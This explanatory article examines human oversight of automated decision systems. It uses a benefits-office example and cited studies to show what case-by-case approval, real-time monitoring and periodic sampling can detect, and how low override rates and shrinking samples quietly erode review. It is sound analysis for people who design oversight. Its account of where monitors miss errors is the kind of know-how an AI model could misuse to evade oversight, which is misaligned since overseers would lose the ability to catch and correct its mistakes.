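# Approving each AI decision or monitoring the system: what each form of human oversight can detect, and how good statistics remove review

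## Two places for a person: approving decisions or watching the system

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person check, correct or stop what a computer system decides. It takes two main forms. With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person has approved or made it. With a *human on the loop*, the system decides by default while a person watches and can stop, change or reverse what it does. Organisations often begin with approval and move to monitoring once the system has a good record. That record can be misleading, because reviewers overturn very few decisions whether they are carefully checking an excellent system or have stopped reading the files.

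A benefits office might use a statistical model to decide claims for housing support. The model compares each application with tax and rent records and proposes to pay or refuse. In the first year, a clerk must open every file, look at the proposal and sign or change it before a letter goes out. In the second year, letters go out automatically while a supervisor watches a dashboard that shows how many claims the model has decided, what share it refused and the most recent cases. She can hold a letter or halt the model. The model has not changed, and the supervisor may well be the former clerk, but letters now go out even when she is on holiday, whereas claims used to pile up when the clerk was away.

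### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, build their definitions on this difference. They think the image of standing "in" or "on" a loop hides more than it explains, so they define each role by what the person causes. A person is in the loop if no run of the decision process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if every default run produces a decision anyway, but the person could intervene in a way that prevents, modifies or overrides it. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process steps in. Baum and Laux call the clerk's role a gate and the supervisor's a switch. If nobody had connected the supervisor's hold button, she would be a spectator rather than on the loop, because she could not intervene.

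Older classifications place such arrangements on a scale of ten levels of automation. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published its best-known version in 2000. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting on it.

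Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6, though the ladder shows this as a step like any other. An approval requirement blocks each decision until the person acts, while a veto window only lets the person stop it. In the benefits office, level 5 requires the clerk's signature on each refusal. At level 6, each refusal would go out after 48 hours unless she objected. She could read the same files with the same care under either rule, but on a day when she reads nothing, the signature rule produces no refusals and the 48-hour rule lets them all through. An office can switch from one rule to the other by changing a software setting, and the staff may hardly notice that their job has changed.

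On Baum and Laux's definition, a clerk who signs four hundred files a day without reading them is still in the loop if the decisions cannot take effect without her endorsement. The definition separates whether the process needs a person from whether that person's judgement affects the decisions. For the second, they use the term *human overseer*, meaning someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who signs by reflex is not a human overseer, and this distinction matters for European law.

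When the supervisor sees a sound decision and leaves it alone, the letter goes out just as it would have without her. Her attention still has value, because she would have stopped a bad letter, but nobody can tell from the record alone whether she was watching or asleep. She becomes necessary to a particular outcome only when she presses the hold button. At that moment she is much like the clerk, who is necessary to every letter.

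### When the monitoring happens

Baum and Laux name three times at which monitoring can happen. The supervisor at the dashboard does real-time monitoring, which they call "synchronous", because she can hold a letter before it takes effect. A colleague who reads a sample of last week's refusals every Monday does periodic monitoring, which they call "asynchronous". He can have the model's settings changed, and the office may reopen an old claim, but he cannot stop a refusal that a family received the previous Wednesday.

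The type of oversight depends on what happens when the delay ends, not on how long it lasts. Suppose the office holds each day's letters until six o'clock so that the supervisor can look through them. If the letters then leave whether or not she has looked, she is a switch, and she is still monitoring in real time because she can act before any letter takes effect. If they wait for her to release them, the definitions imply that she is a gate for the whole batch.

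The last option is to set limits in advance ("anticipatory" monitoring). The office manager might rule that the model may never refuse a household with a child under five, and that such cases must go to a clerk. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design because the manager sets the limit for a system already in service and for a particular use, and can revise it after seeing the results. In the EU's AI Act, whose terms they borrow, the *provider* develops the system and the *deployer* uses it under its own authority. The benefits office is a deployer. It sets limits, runs the model and inspects the output in repeated rounds, all within the longer period in which the provider is responsible for the system's design and updates.

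The supervisor and her Monday colleague each judge whether a given decision was acceptable, while the manager, who sets limits in advance, judges whether the range of decisions open to the model is narrow enough. Baum and Laux suggest that such limits may still work for AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own and act too fast and too often for a person to monitor. They leave the full argument for later work.

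### One person in both places

A person can be in the loop for one part of a system and on the loop for another. In Baum and Laux's example, a car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver objects. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, so the driver is neither in nor on the loop for braking, but may be able to set a limit in advance by adjusting its sensitivity. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on the specific decision. The benefits office might require its clerk to sign refusals, while small payments go out automatically and appear on her screen.

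A clerk who must approve each decision and also monitor the system is part of the process she is supposed to watch, and she has a queue to clear and a stake in the results. Baum and Laux see two ways to reduce this conflict, though they think neither removes it. The office can have someone else look for patterns across many decisions, or it can design the software to show the clerk where her judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

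They also consider how the person arrives at a judgement. A judge who receives a computed risk of reoffending still has legal reasoning and impressions of the case that do not depend on the score. A surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality overlay could not form the same judgement without the machine. A less clear case is a clinician who has supervised an intensive-care warning system for so long that she now judges danger by the model's criteria. She can override the system, but she does so using what she learned from it. The same could happen in the benefits office, where a supervisor who learned to recognise suspicious claims from the model's flags would be a poor check on those flags.

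### Where the words came from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In remotely controlled machines, the loop was an actual circuit that carried signals from sensors to a controller and commands from the controller to motors. An operator could join the circuit to watch, steer or reprogram the machine, which engineers called supervisory control.

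Military planners then used the words to describe how much they meant to delegate. In 2009 the U.S. Air Force's plan for unmanned aircraft, *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that fire under a human who can override them, and those that fire without any human input. The organisation, which was campaigning for a ban, added that some weapons with a human on the loop are effectively out of the loop because the supervision is so limited. American policy used other terms for much the same categories. The Pentagon's directive says "semi-autonomous" where others say "human in the loop", as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, and the Congressional Research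 Service's *Defense Primer* matches the directive's "human-supervised" weapons to "human on the loop".

In machine learning, "human in the loop" has yet another meaning. The human may be an annotator who labels the training examples a program is least certain about. The annotator helps build a model but does not approve decisions about anyone.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the "loop" metaphor fits decision systems badly. A refusal of housing support goes to the claimant and does not routinely go back to the sources of the data, so there is no loop. They add that in everyday speech, being "kept in the loop" means receiving information, usually without being expected to act on it. The phrase can therefore cover both a clerk who must sign every file and a manager who gets a weekly email. By "humanwashing" they mean the use of such language to make a system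 look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Baum and Laux's definitions answer part of this objection because they would work just as well without the word "loop".

This vagueness matters when a regulator asks a firm how it makes decisions. On 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, published a report on automated hiring, based on evidence from more than 30 employers, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). Most employers believed that their tools only supported human decisions. They said that hiring managers reviewed the candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and selected people by hand. The ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. In one of its case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber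 or green, and the manager concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, even though the manager clicks to reject each candidate.

If the tool could not reject anyone without that click, the manager was in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. The employer's description would then be true but would still mislead the regulator about how much human judgement the rejected candidates had received. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers who did not think they were making automated decisions had not put in place the safeguards the law requires for such decisions. The ICO examined processes, not outcomes, so we cannot tell from its report how many candidates lost a job they should have had.

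### Why a person in either place may stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The clerk shows it when she signs a refusal that the file in front of her contradicts, and the supervisor shows it when she lets a strange-looking letter go because she presumes the model has information she lacks. Unlike simple lack of time, automation bias involves giving too little weight to evidence the person can see, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Human Rights Watch illustrates the bias with an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The writer Peter W. Singer reported that its operators had half a second to override it, and that few were willing to challenge what they saw as the machine's better judgement. Nobody can weigh evidence in half a second, so it is unclear from this example how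 much of their deference was bias.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how monitoring affects the person who does it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. The first operators of an automated plant may still have them from years of manual control, but their successors will not. Experiments on vigilance had also found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And where a computer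 weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. Her remedies included alarms, practice on simulators and a short period of manual control in every shift. The benefits supervisor could apply the last of these by deciding some claims herself each week, without first seeing the model's answer.

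## What each form of supervision can detect

People overseeing an AI system can stop an error only if the information they see reveals it. They can spot a misread payslip in a single file, but they have to compare many files over time to notice a slow decline in the model's accuracy. The clerk who approves each claim, the supervisor who watches the dashboard and the colleague who reads last week's decisions therefore find different errors, however careful they are.

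Suppose the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month and its model has an error rate of 2%, so 200 decisions are wrong before review. If clerks review every file with a catch rate of 50%, they stop 100 wrong letters and the other 100 go out. The error rate is higher for group B, the one in five claimants who moved to the country recently and have short tax records. The model gets 4% of their claims wrong, against 1.5% for everyone else (group A), which makes 80 errors in 2,000 group B cases and 120 in 8,000 group A cases.

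The table sorts errors by what would reveal them.

| What reveals the error | Case-by-case review | Real-time monitoring | Periodic monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake visible in one file | Yes, and in time, if the clerk notices | In time, but only if the supervisor opens that file | Only if the sample includes the file, and after the letter has gone |
| A fact the reviewer knows and the system lacks | Yes, and in time, if she can change the decision | Rarely, because she seldom studies one case | Only if auditors gather new evidence, and late |
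| A plausible error repeated in every file of one kind | Unlikely, since each file looks normal | Only if the totals shift suddenly, and then in time for most cases | Yes, given independent correct answers, but in time only for later cases |
| A gradual decline in accuracy | Unlikely | Unlikely, since no single day looks unusual | Yes, over several samples, after some harm |
| A difference between groups | No | Only if the dashboard splits results by group | Yes, with enough cases from each group, but in time only for later cases |
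| A rare severe failure | Possible, and in time, but people often miss rare errors | In time, if an alarm picks it out | A small sample usually misses it, and any discovery comes late |

### What one file can show

Suppose the model reads a monthly wage as a weekly one and proposes a refusal. A clerk who compares the payslip with the model's figure can correct the mistake before the letter goes out. The supervisor could do the same, but 10,000 decisions a month means about 500 letters every working day, or roughly one a minute. If she checks a random tenth of the letters and notices half the errors in them, she stops 10 wrong letters a month, compared with 100 for the clerks.

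The clerks' better result takes a lot of labour. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines the reviews that American states conduct before issuing food assistance. In one state, experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes a case to check income alone and about seven and a half for a broader check. At five minutes each, reviewing the benefits office's files would take more than 800 hours a month, or full-time work for five or six clerks.

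An office that cannot afford this has to choose which files to open. Chohlas-Wood simulated two aids: a risk score that ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and an AI tool that flags specific discrepancies in the documents. Under the main assumptions, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review guided by both. The simulation also assumed that reviewers catch 50% of errors in an ordinary check of one part of a case and 80% of real errors that the tool has flagged, so the result depends on how well real reviewers and a real tool would perform.

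A clerk may also know something that is in no file. If she has heard that a local factory closed last week, she knows that the wages it paid a claimant have stopped, even though they appear in his tax record. Nobody could discover this by checking the model against its own data, so such knowledge is one of the better reasons for having a person look at each case, though it helps the claimant only if the software lets the clerk use it.

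*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition precise. It treats the person as an "oracle", which in computability theory is an outside source that a program can consult. A consultation is a "real query" only if different answers can lead the program to different outputs, and an emergency stop does not count as an output. In "trivial monitoring" the program makes no real queries, so the person can only let it run or stop it. In "endpoint action" the program makes one real query at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction" the program makes several real queries, with no limit set in advance, and uses the answers as it continues computing.

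If the clerk's screen offers only "release" and "block", she can block the factory worker's refusal but cannot change it to an award. On this definition she is doing trivial monitoring, even though no letter goes out unless she releases it and Baum and Laux would place her in the loop. If she can replace the refusal with an award, she has endpoint action. If she can enter the job loss, look at the new calculation and correct it again, she has involved interaction.

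Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety because the person gets more chances to notice and correct a problem. They infer this from the definitions and did not test it on reviewers. They also acknowledge that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement, and that it is hard to verify how much a person contributes, since developers could ask for her judgement and then ignore it. The value of a stop button alone depends on the task. Stopping a machine may prevent an injury, but blocking a decision to refuse a family money still leaves them without it.

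### Patterns across many files

If the model counts a one-off back payment as regular monthly income, clerks may approve every resulting refusal. The payslip is genuine, the amount matches and the refusal follows from it, so clerks who don't already suspect this mistake will see nothing in the file that contradicts the model.

An overall catch rate can hide a type of error that clerks never catch. If 100 of the 200 errors were slips that clerks always noticed and the other 100 were back-payment errors that they never noticed, the catch rate would still be 50%. A second clerk who reread every file would stop another 50 wrong letters if every error had an even chance of being noticed, but none if the remaining errors were all back-payment errors, which look right.

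Case-by-case review also leaves a gap between the groups. If clerks catch half the errors in each group, 40 wrong letters still go to group B and 60 to group A. The error rate falls to 2% for group B and 0.75% for group A, so group B's rate is still more than two and a half times as high. If five clerks share the work, each sees about 16 group B errors a month among 2,000 files, and a clerk might correct several of them without suspecting a pattern.

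*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or stop single outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer look at results in aggregate and can retrain the model or redesign the work around it. People in the compliance layer enforce the law and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient's scan, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the model's performance over time.

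People in each layer also pass information to the other layers. Three clerks in the benefits office might each correct one back-payment case without looking further, but a colleague who received all three corrections could ask whether the model was making the same mistake elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four settings, and in the hiring setting it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This was a design exercise, and they did not measure whether layered oversight catches more errors.

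Real-time monitoring is most useful when a pattern appears suddenly. If a software update doubles the refusal rate in one morning, the supervisor can halt the model before that day's letters go out, while a clerk reviewing a few dozen files might put the change down to chance. But refusals may also rise for a good reason, such as a new income limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such monitoring needs a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one. A dashboard total seldom provides that, so the supervisor still has to open some files.

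### What a sample can show

The colleague who reads old decisions on Mondays cannot read all of them, so he is likely to miss some errors. If a share *p* of all cases contains a certain error, one randomly chosen case is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such cases are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. His chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

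Suppose that once in 1,000 cases the model merges the records of two people with similar names, and a family loses the support that pays its rent. This happens about ten times a month. A random sample of 300 files has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of containing at least one example, so in about three months out of four the colleague sees none. He would need about 3,000 files for a 95% chance. If he read 300 a month for a year, he would have a 97% chance, but by then the model would have made the mistake about 120 times.

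A system may still be making errors even if a sample of its decisions contains none. The "rule of three" puts the highest error rate reasonably compatible with such a sample at about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of files checked. The rule comes from setting the chance of finding no errors, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 5%, where *p* is the error rate, and taking natural logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 files without an error, the 95% upper bound is about 1%, which in this office could still mean 100 wrong decisions a month.

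Both formulas assume that the reader recognises every error he sees. If he catches only half of them, his chance of finding a merged record falls from 26% to about 14%, and the upper bound after a clean sample rises from 1% to 2%, which is the office's actual error rate. In about one sample in twenty, he would report no errors in 300 files, even though the office makes 200 mistakes a month. The formulas also assume that he draws files at random from the whole period. If he takes them all from Monday's pile, he cannot find a fault that occurred only on Thursday.

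Detecting differences between groups requires even larger samples. In a random sample of 300 files, he can expect two to three errors among about 60 files from group B and three to four among about 240 from group A. With numbers this small, group B appears to do no worse than group A in about one sample out of five. To have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference (at the usual 5% level), he would need roughly 700 files from each group. He would also have to sample each group separately, because a simple random sample contains about four group A files for every one from group B.

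A hiring example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) has the same weakness. A system invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. The article treats this as numerical evidence of unfairness but notes that the overseer or her superior must often decide whether the result is actually unfair. With so few candidates, inviting one more woman would remove the difference.

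Gradual decline is hard to see for a similar reason. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the expected number of errors in a monthly sample of 300 files rises from six to nine. But even at a 2% rate, a sample contains nine or more errors about 15% of the time, so one month with nine errors is weak evidence of a decline. Three months of samples would give clearer evidence, but in that time the office would make 300 more wrong decisions than it would have at the old rate.

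### Records and correct answers

The Monday colleague in the benefits office reads only refusals, so he will never find a claim that the model wrongly paid, however large his sample. He also needs to know what the office did in each case, which a log of the model's scores may not show. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a record of actions, not just predictions, a condition of reviewing aggregate performance.

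Gaube and colleagues add that overseers must be able to notice the relevant information and interpret it correctly. The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, a case study in Chiodo and colleagues, shows how an early warning can fail for lack of detail. The cathedral's alarm system detected the fire and alerted the monitoring office, but did not specify exactly where the fire was. A guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than half an hour passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade.

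Even a complete log of decisions does not show which of them were wrong. Someone has to work out the correct answers independently and compare. The American food assistance programme does this every month. As Chohlas-Wood describes, state administrators draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information about their circumstances. They can discover income from a job that the household never disclosed. A reviewer who checks the application before payment can find a wage that a caseworker entered wrongly, because the payslip is in the file, but cannot find the undisclosed job, because the file has no record of it. The periodic audit can therefore find errors that case-by-case review misses, though only after the state has paid.

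Some comparisons can be made without knowing which decisions were correct. The benefits office can calculate from its log how often it refuses each group, but it has to investigate individual claims to learn how often those refusals are wrong. Appeals provide corrections with less work, but they are a biased sample because people who received too much money have little reason to appeal and some people with a good case never do.

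### Watching for something that rarely happens

The reviewers' catch rate, assumed to be fixed so far, changes in practice with how long they watch and how often they find anything.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention goes back to Norman Mackworth, a psychologist whom the British air force asked in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he devised. Observers watched a hand move around a plain clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. His results, published in 1948, showed accuracy falling by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Many later experiments found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. In one from 1978,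 published by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, 52 people watched a simulated display for highly automated air traffic control and took longer to notice signals as the two-hour session went on.

The National Academies also describe experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed signals. A supervisor with a varied screen may therefore show less decline than Mackworth's observers did.

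Researchers still disagree about why performance declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this dispute to 1963, when two research teams reached opposite conclusions, and add that observers may stop attending for a while. In the benefits office, a supervisor who notices odd letters but no longer holds them might need clearer rules for intervening, whereas one whose mind has wandered might need a rest. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

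Rarity causes a separate problem, the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The office's clerks find something wrong in at most one file in fifty, which is much closer to the 1% condition.

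Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common, according to the trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport staff examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Only the fourth set contained many weapons. Staff detected a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

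People can miss a much larger share of the rarest targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The benefits office's merged records, at one case in 1,000, are in the rarer group, so clerks who did no better than the players would stop fewer than three of the ten each month. This is only a rough guide, because reading a claim is different from scanning a picture.

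One reason for the effect may be boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for 27 of them and in half for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People again missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The study cannot establish that mind wandering caused the misses, because it relied on people's own reports and the experimenters did not control whose mind wandered.

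Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms. The benefits office could copy this method by planting known errors in the clerks' queue, which would also let it measure the share they catch. The clerks would probably hold up more correct letters as a result.

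People who review old records have trouble staying engaged too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months reading conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. A new filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, but the tutors still doubted that their comments had any effect. They had some reason to, since the course team had used the comments to update the assistant only once. The study did not measure how many bad answers the tutors overlooked. Still, the benefits office could easily tell its Monday reader which of his findings led it to reopen a claim or change a setting.

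## How a good average can remove the reviewer

The manager of the benefits office cannot count the errors that clerks miss, because those errors go unrecorded. The monthly report includes the override rate, which is the share of the model's proposals that clerks reject or change. If that rate is only 2%, the manager may conclude that the clerks' review is hardly needed, but the rate can also be low because clerks review poorly.

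### Two branches with the same override rate

The override rate depends on three quantities: the error rate *e*, the catch rate *d*, and the rate *f* at which clerks wrongly override correct proposals. Clerks rightly change a share *e·d* of all decisions and wrongly change a share (1 − *e*)·*f*, so the override rate *r* is

*r* = *e·d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose the office has a northern and a southern branch, each making 10,000 decisions a month. Clerks in both branches wrongly change 1% of correct proposals. The northern branch has a worse model and less careful clerks.

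| Per month | Northern branch | Southern branch |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 96% |
| Model errors that clerks correct | 100 | 96 |
| Correct proposals that clerks wrongly change | 95 | 99 |
| Total overrides | 195 | 195 |
| Model errors that go out | 400 | 4 |

Both branches report an override rate of 1.95%, but uncaught errors make up 4% of decisions in the north and 0.04% in the south.

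The override rate is a fair measure of how much the clerks change, which is about the same in both branches, but not of how much they should have changed. Better review could stop up to 400 more wrong letters a month in the north, and only four in the south.

Rearranging the formula gives *e* = (*r* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*). With an override rate of 1.95% and *f* at 1%, the model's error rate is just under 1% if clerks catch every error, 5% if they catch a fifth, and more than 10% if they catch a tenth. A clerk who changed 1.95% of files at random would produce the same override rate, whatever the model's error rate.

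The manager could have an expert decide which of the 195 overrides were justified. This would separate the 100 good corrections in the north from the 95 bad ones, but the south has 96 good corrections, so the two branches would still look alike. To tell them apart, someone has to measure the catch rate or the error rate directly.

### How review shrinks

A manager who relies on the override rate can make a reasonable-sounding case for cutting review. In the benefits office as described so far, the error rate is 2% and the catch rate 50%. If clerks also wrongly change 1% of correct proposals, the override rate is 1.98%. At five minutes a file, they spend more than 800 hours a month to change 198 proposals, or over four hours for each change. The manager therefore cuts the time to three minutes, and later to one. Suppose that clerks with less time notice fewer errors and also raise fewer mistaken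 objections:

| Minutes per file | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Overrides a month | Errors caught | Errors sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1% | 198 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.6% | 119 | 60 | 140 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 40 | 20 | 180 |

The override rate falls by four-fifths, although the model is as inaccurate as before. After each cut, the lower rate makes the cut seem safe and the remaining review seem even more wasteful. The catch rates here are invented, and real clerks might miss few additional errors at first if five minutes was more than they needed. But the manager could not tell this from the override rate, which falls both when clerks miss more errors and when they stop making mistaken objections.

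A real improvement in the model can start the same cycle, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

Giving the clerks back their five minutes may not restore the old catch rate, because skills fade without use, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, raises the same worry about lawyers who review contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them, but it does not measure the loss.

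Weak review can also affect the model. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which this training reinforces poor oversight. The benefits office would create a similar loop if it retrained its model on the clerks' signed decisions. Each wrong refusal a clerk signed would enter the training data as a correct answer.

Ending review removes the evidence the office used to estimate its error rate. If the office learns of errors only when clerks correct them, it knows of 100 a month when clerks spend five minutes on each file, 60 when they spend three and 20 when they spend one. Its apparent error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% while the true rate stays at 2%. Once letters go out without review, clerks correct nothing, and the count of known errors is zero however badly the model performs. The office can still quote its last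 estimate, but that figure describes the claims, rules and model of an earlier period. If employers later change the format of their payslips, the office will have no new corrections from which to notice any rise in errors.

### How review can end without a decision to end it

An office can lose most of its review without anyone proposing to end it. A target of 160 files a day gives a clerk who works eight hours three minutes per file. If one of five clerks leaves and the office does not replace them, the other four have a fifth less time per file. If claims double and the staff stays the same, the time halves. In all three cases a clerk still signs every letter, so the office can truthfully report that it has a human in the loop.

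A periodic check can shrink too, and a smaller sample is more likely to contain no errors. If the error rate is 2%, a random sample of 300 decisions has about a 0.2% chance of containing none. The chance is 13% for a sample of 100 and 36% for a sample of 50. A manager who cuts the sample after a good result therefore makes the next good result more likely, even if the model has not improved.

Many systems attach a confidence score to each decision, and an office may send letters automatically when the score is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold starts at 95%, then drops to 90% and then to 85%. Each time, the manager can point to the lack of complaints about the letters already sent automatically. But clerks now see only the cases that score below the threshold. If the model counts a one-off back payment as monthly income and gives those decisions high scores, the resulting refusals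 skip review from the start, so no clerk corrects them.

Software settings can also remove the reviewer. A supplier may ship an update that releases small payments automatically unless the customer turns the feature off. A clerk who is tired of confirming the same kind of claim may tick "don't ask again", which removes every later confirmation of that kind. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. A clerk in that state may see the tick box as a way to stop pretending to review claims, and she may be right that her approvals had become worthless.

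The remedy depends on who, if anyone, chose to reduce review. When a post stays empty or a default setting stays on, perhaps nobody decided to weaken review, so nobody has a reason to check what happened to the errors. The office could prevent this by setting a minimum time per file and making a named person responsible for it.

In other offices, the decision is split among many people. Five managers might in turn lower the threshold by two points each. Each can defend a small change from what the previous manager accepted, but none of them approved the full move from 95% to 85%. It would help to compare each proposal with the original arrangement rather than with last month's.

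Sometimes a person with authority decides to cut review based on a figure that does not measure the right thing. Minimum review times and responsible managers do not prevent this mistake. Someone has to ask which errors the figure would reveal before the decision is made.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, in fields that included telecommunications, banking, defence and government. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default. Many expected to reduce review gradually by moving to a human on the loop, though few had done so. Interviewees at software firms also said the work of checking AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it, so time per case can fall even if nobody sets a new target.

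One interviewee, a consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at first, but said companies could "incrementally release the human" once confidence in the system had grown. He also described a case in which engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The earlier tests had given the engineers good reason for confidence, but in a narrower task.

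Another interviewee, who worked on defence surveillance, saw national law as the obstacle to removing the human reviewer, because it makes a person responsible for lethal decisions. He expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the study is better evidence of how practitioners think about removing the reviewer than of how often it happens. It also did not measure what happens to errors after the reviewer is removed.

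### Lavender and the 90% figure

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports that during the war in Gaza, the Israeli military measured an AI system's error rate and then dropped a requirement to check its results. The article, published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system, called Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

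According to +972's report, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's targets about two weeks into the war. They found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then authorised sweeping use of the system, and officers no longer had to check independently why it had marked someone or examine the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

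If this account is right, the sample was large enough, since several hundred random cases can estimate an overall error rate to within about three or four percentage points. But 90% accuracy means that one person in ten was wrongly marked, which would be about 3,700 of 37,000 people. An error rate that high is a reason to check each case. The 20-second check could catch a wrongly marked woman but not a wrongly marked man. An officer still authorised each strike, but officers no longer had to do the work that might have revealed most errors.

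The figure also measured only affiliation, not who else was in the building, and Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked targeted people in their homes, with their families present. The figure might not apply to a longer list, either. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, explain in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that everyone above an adjustable threshold becomes a target. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so a sample drawn at a higher threshold could overstate the accuracy for the people added.

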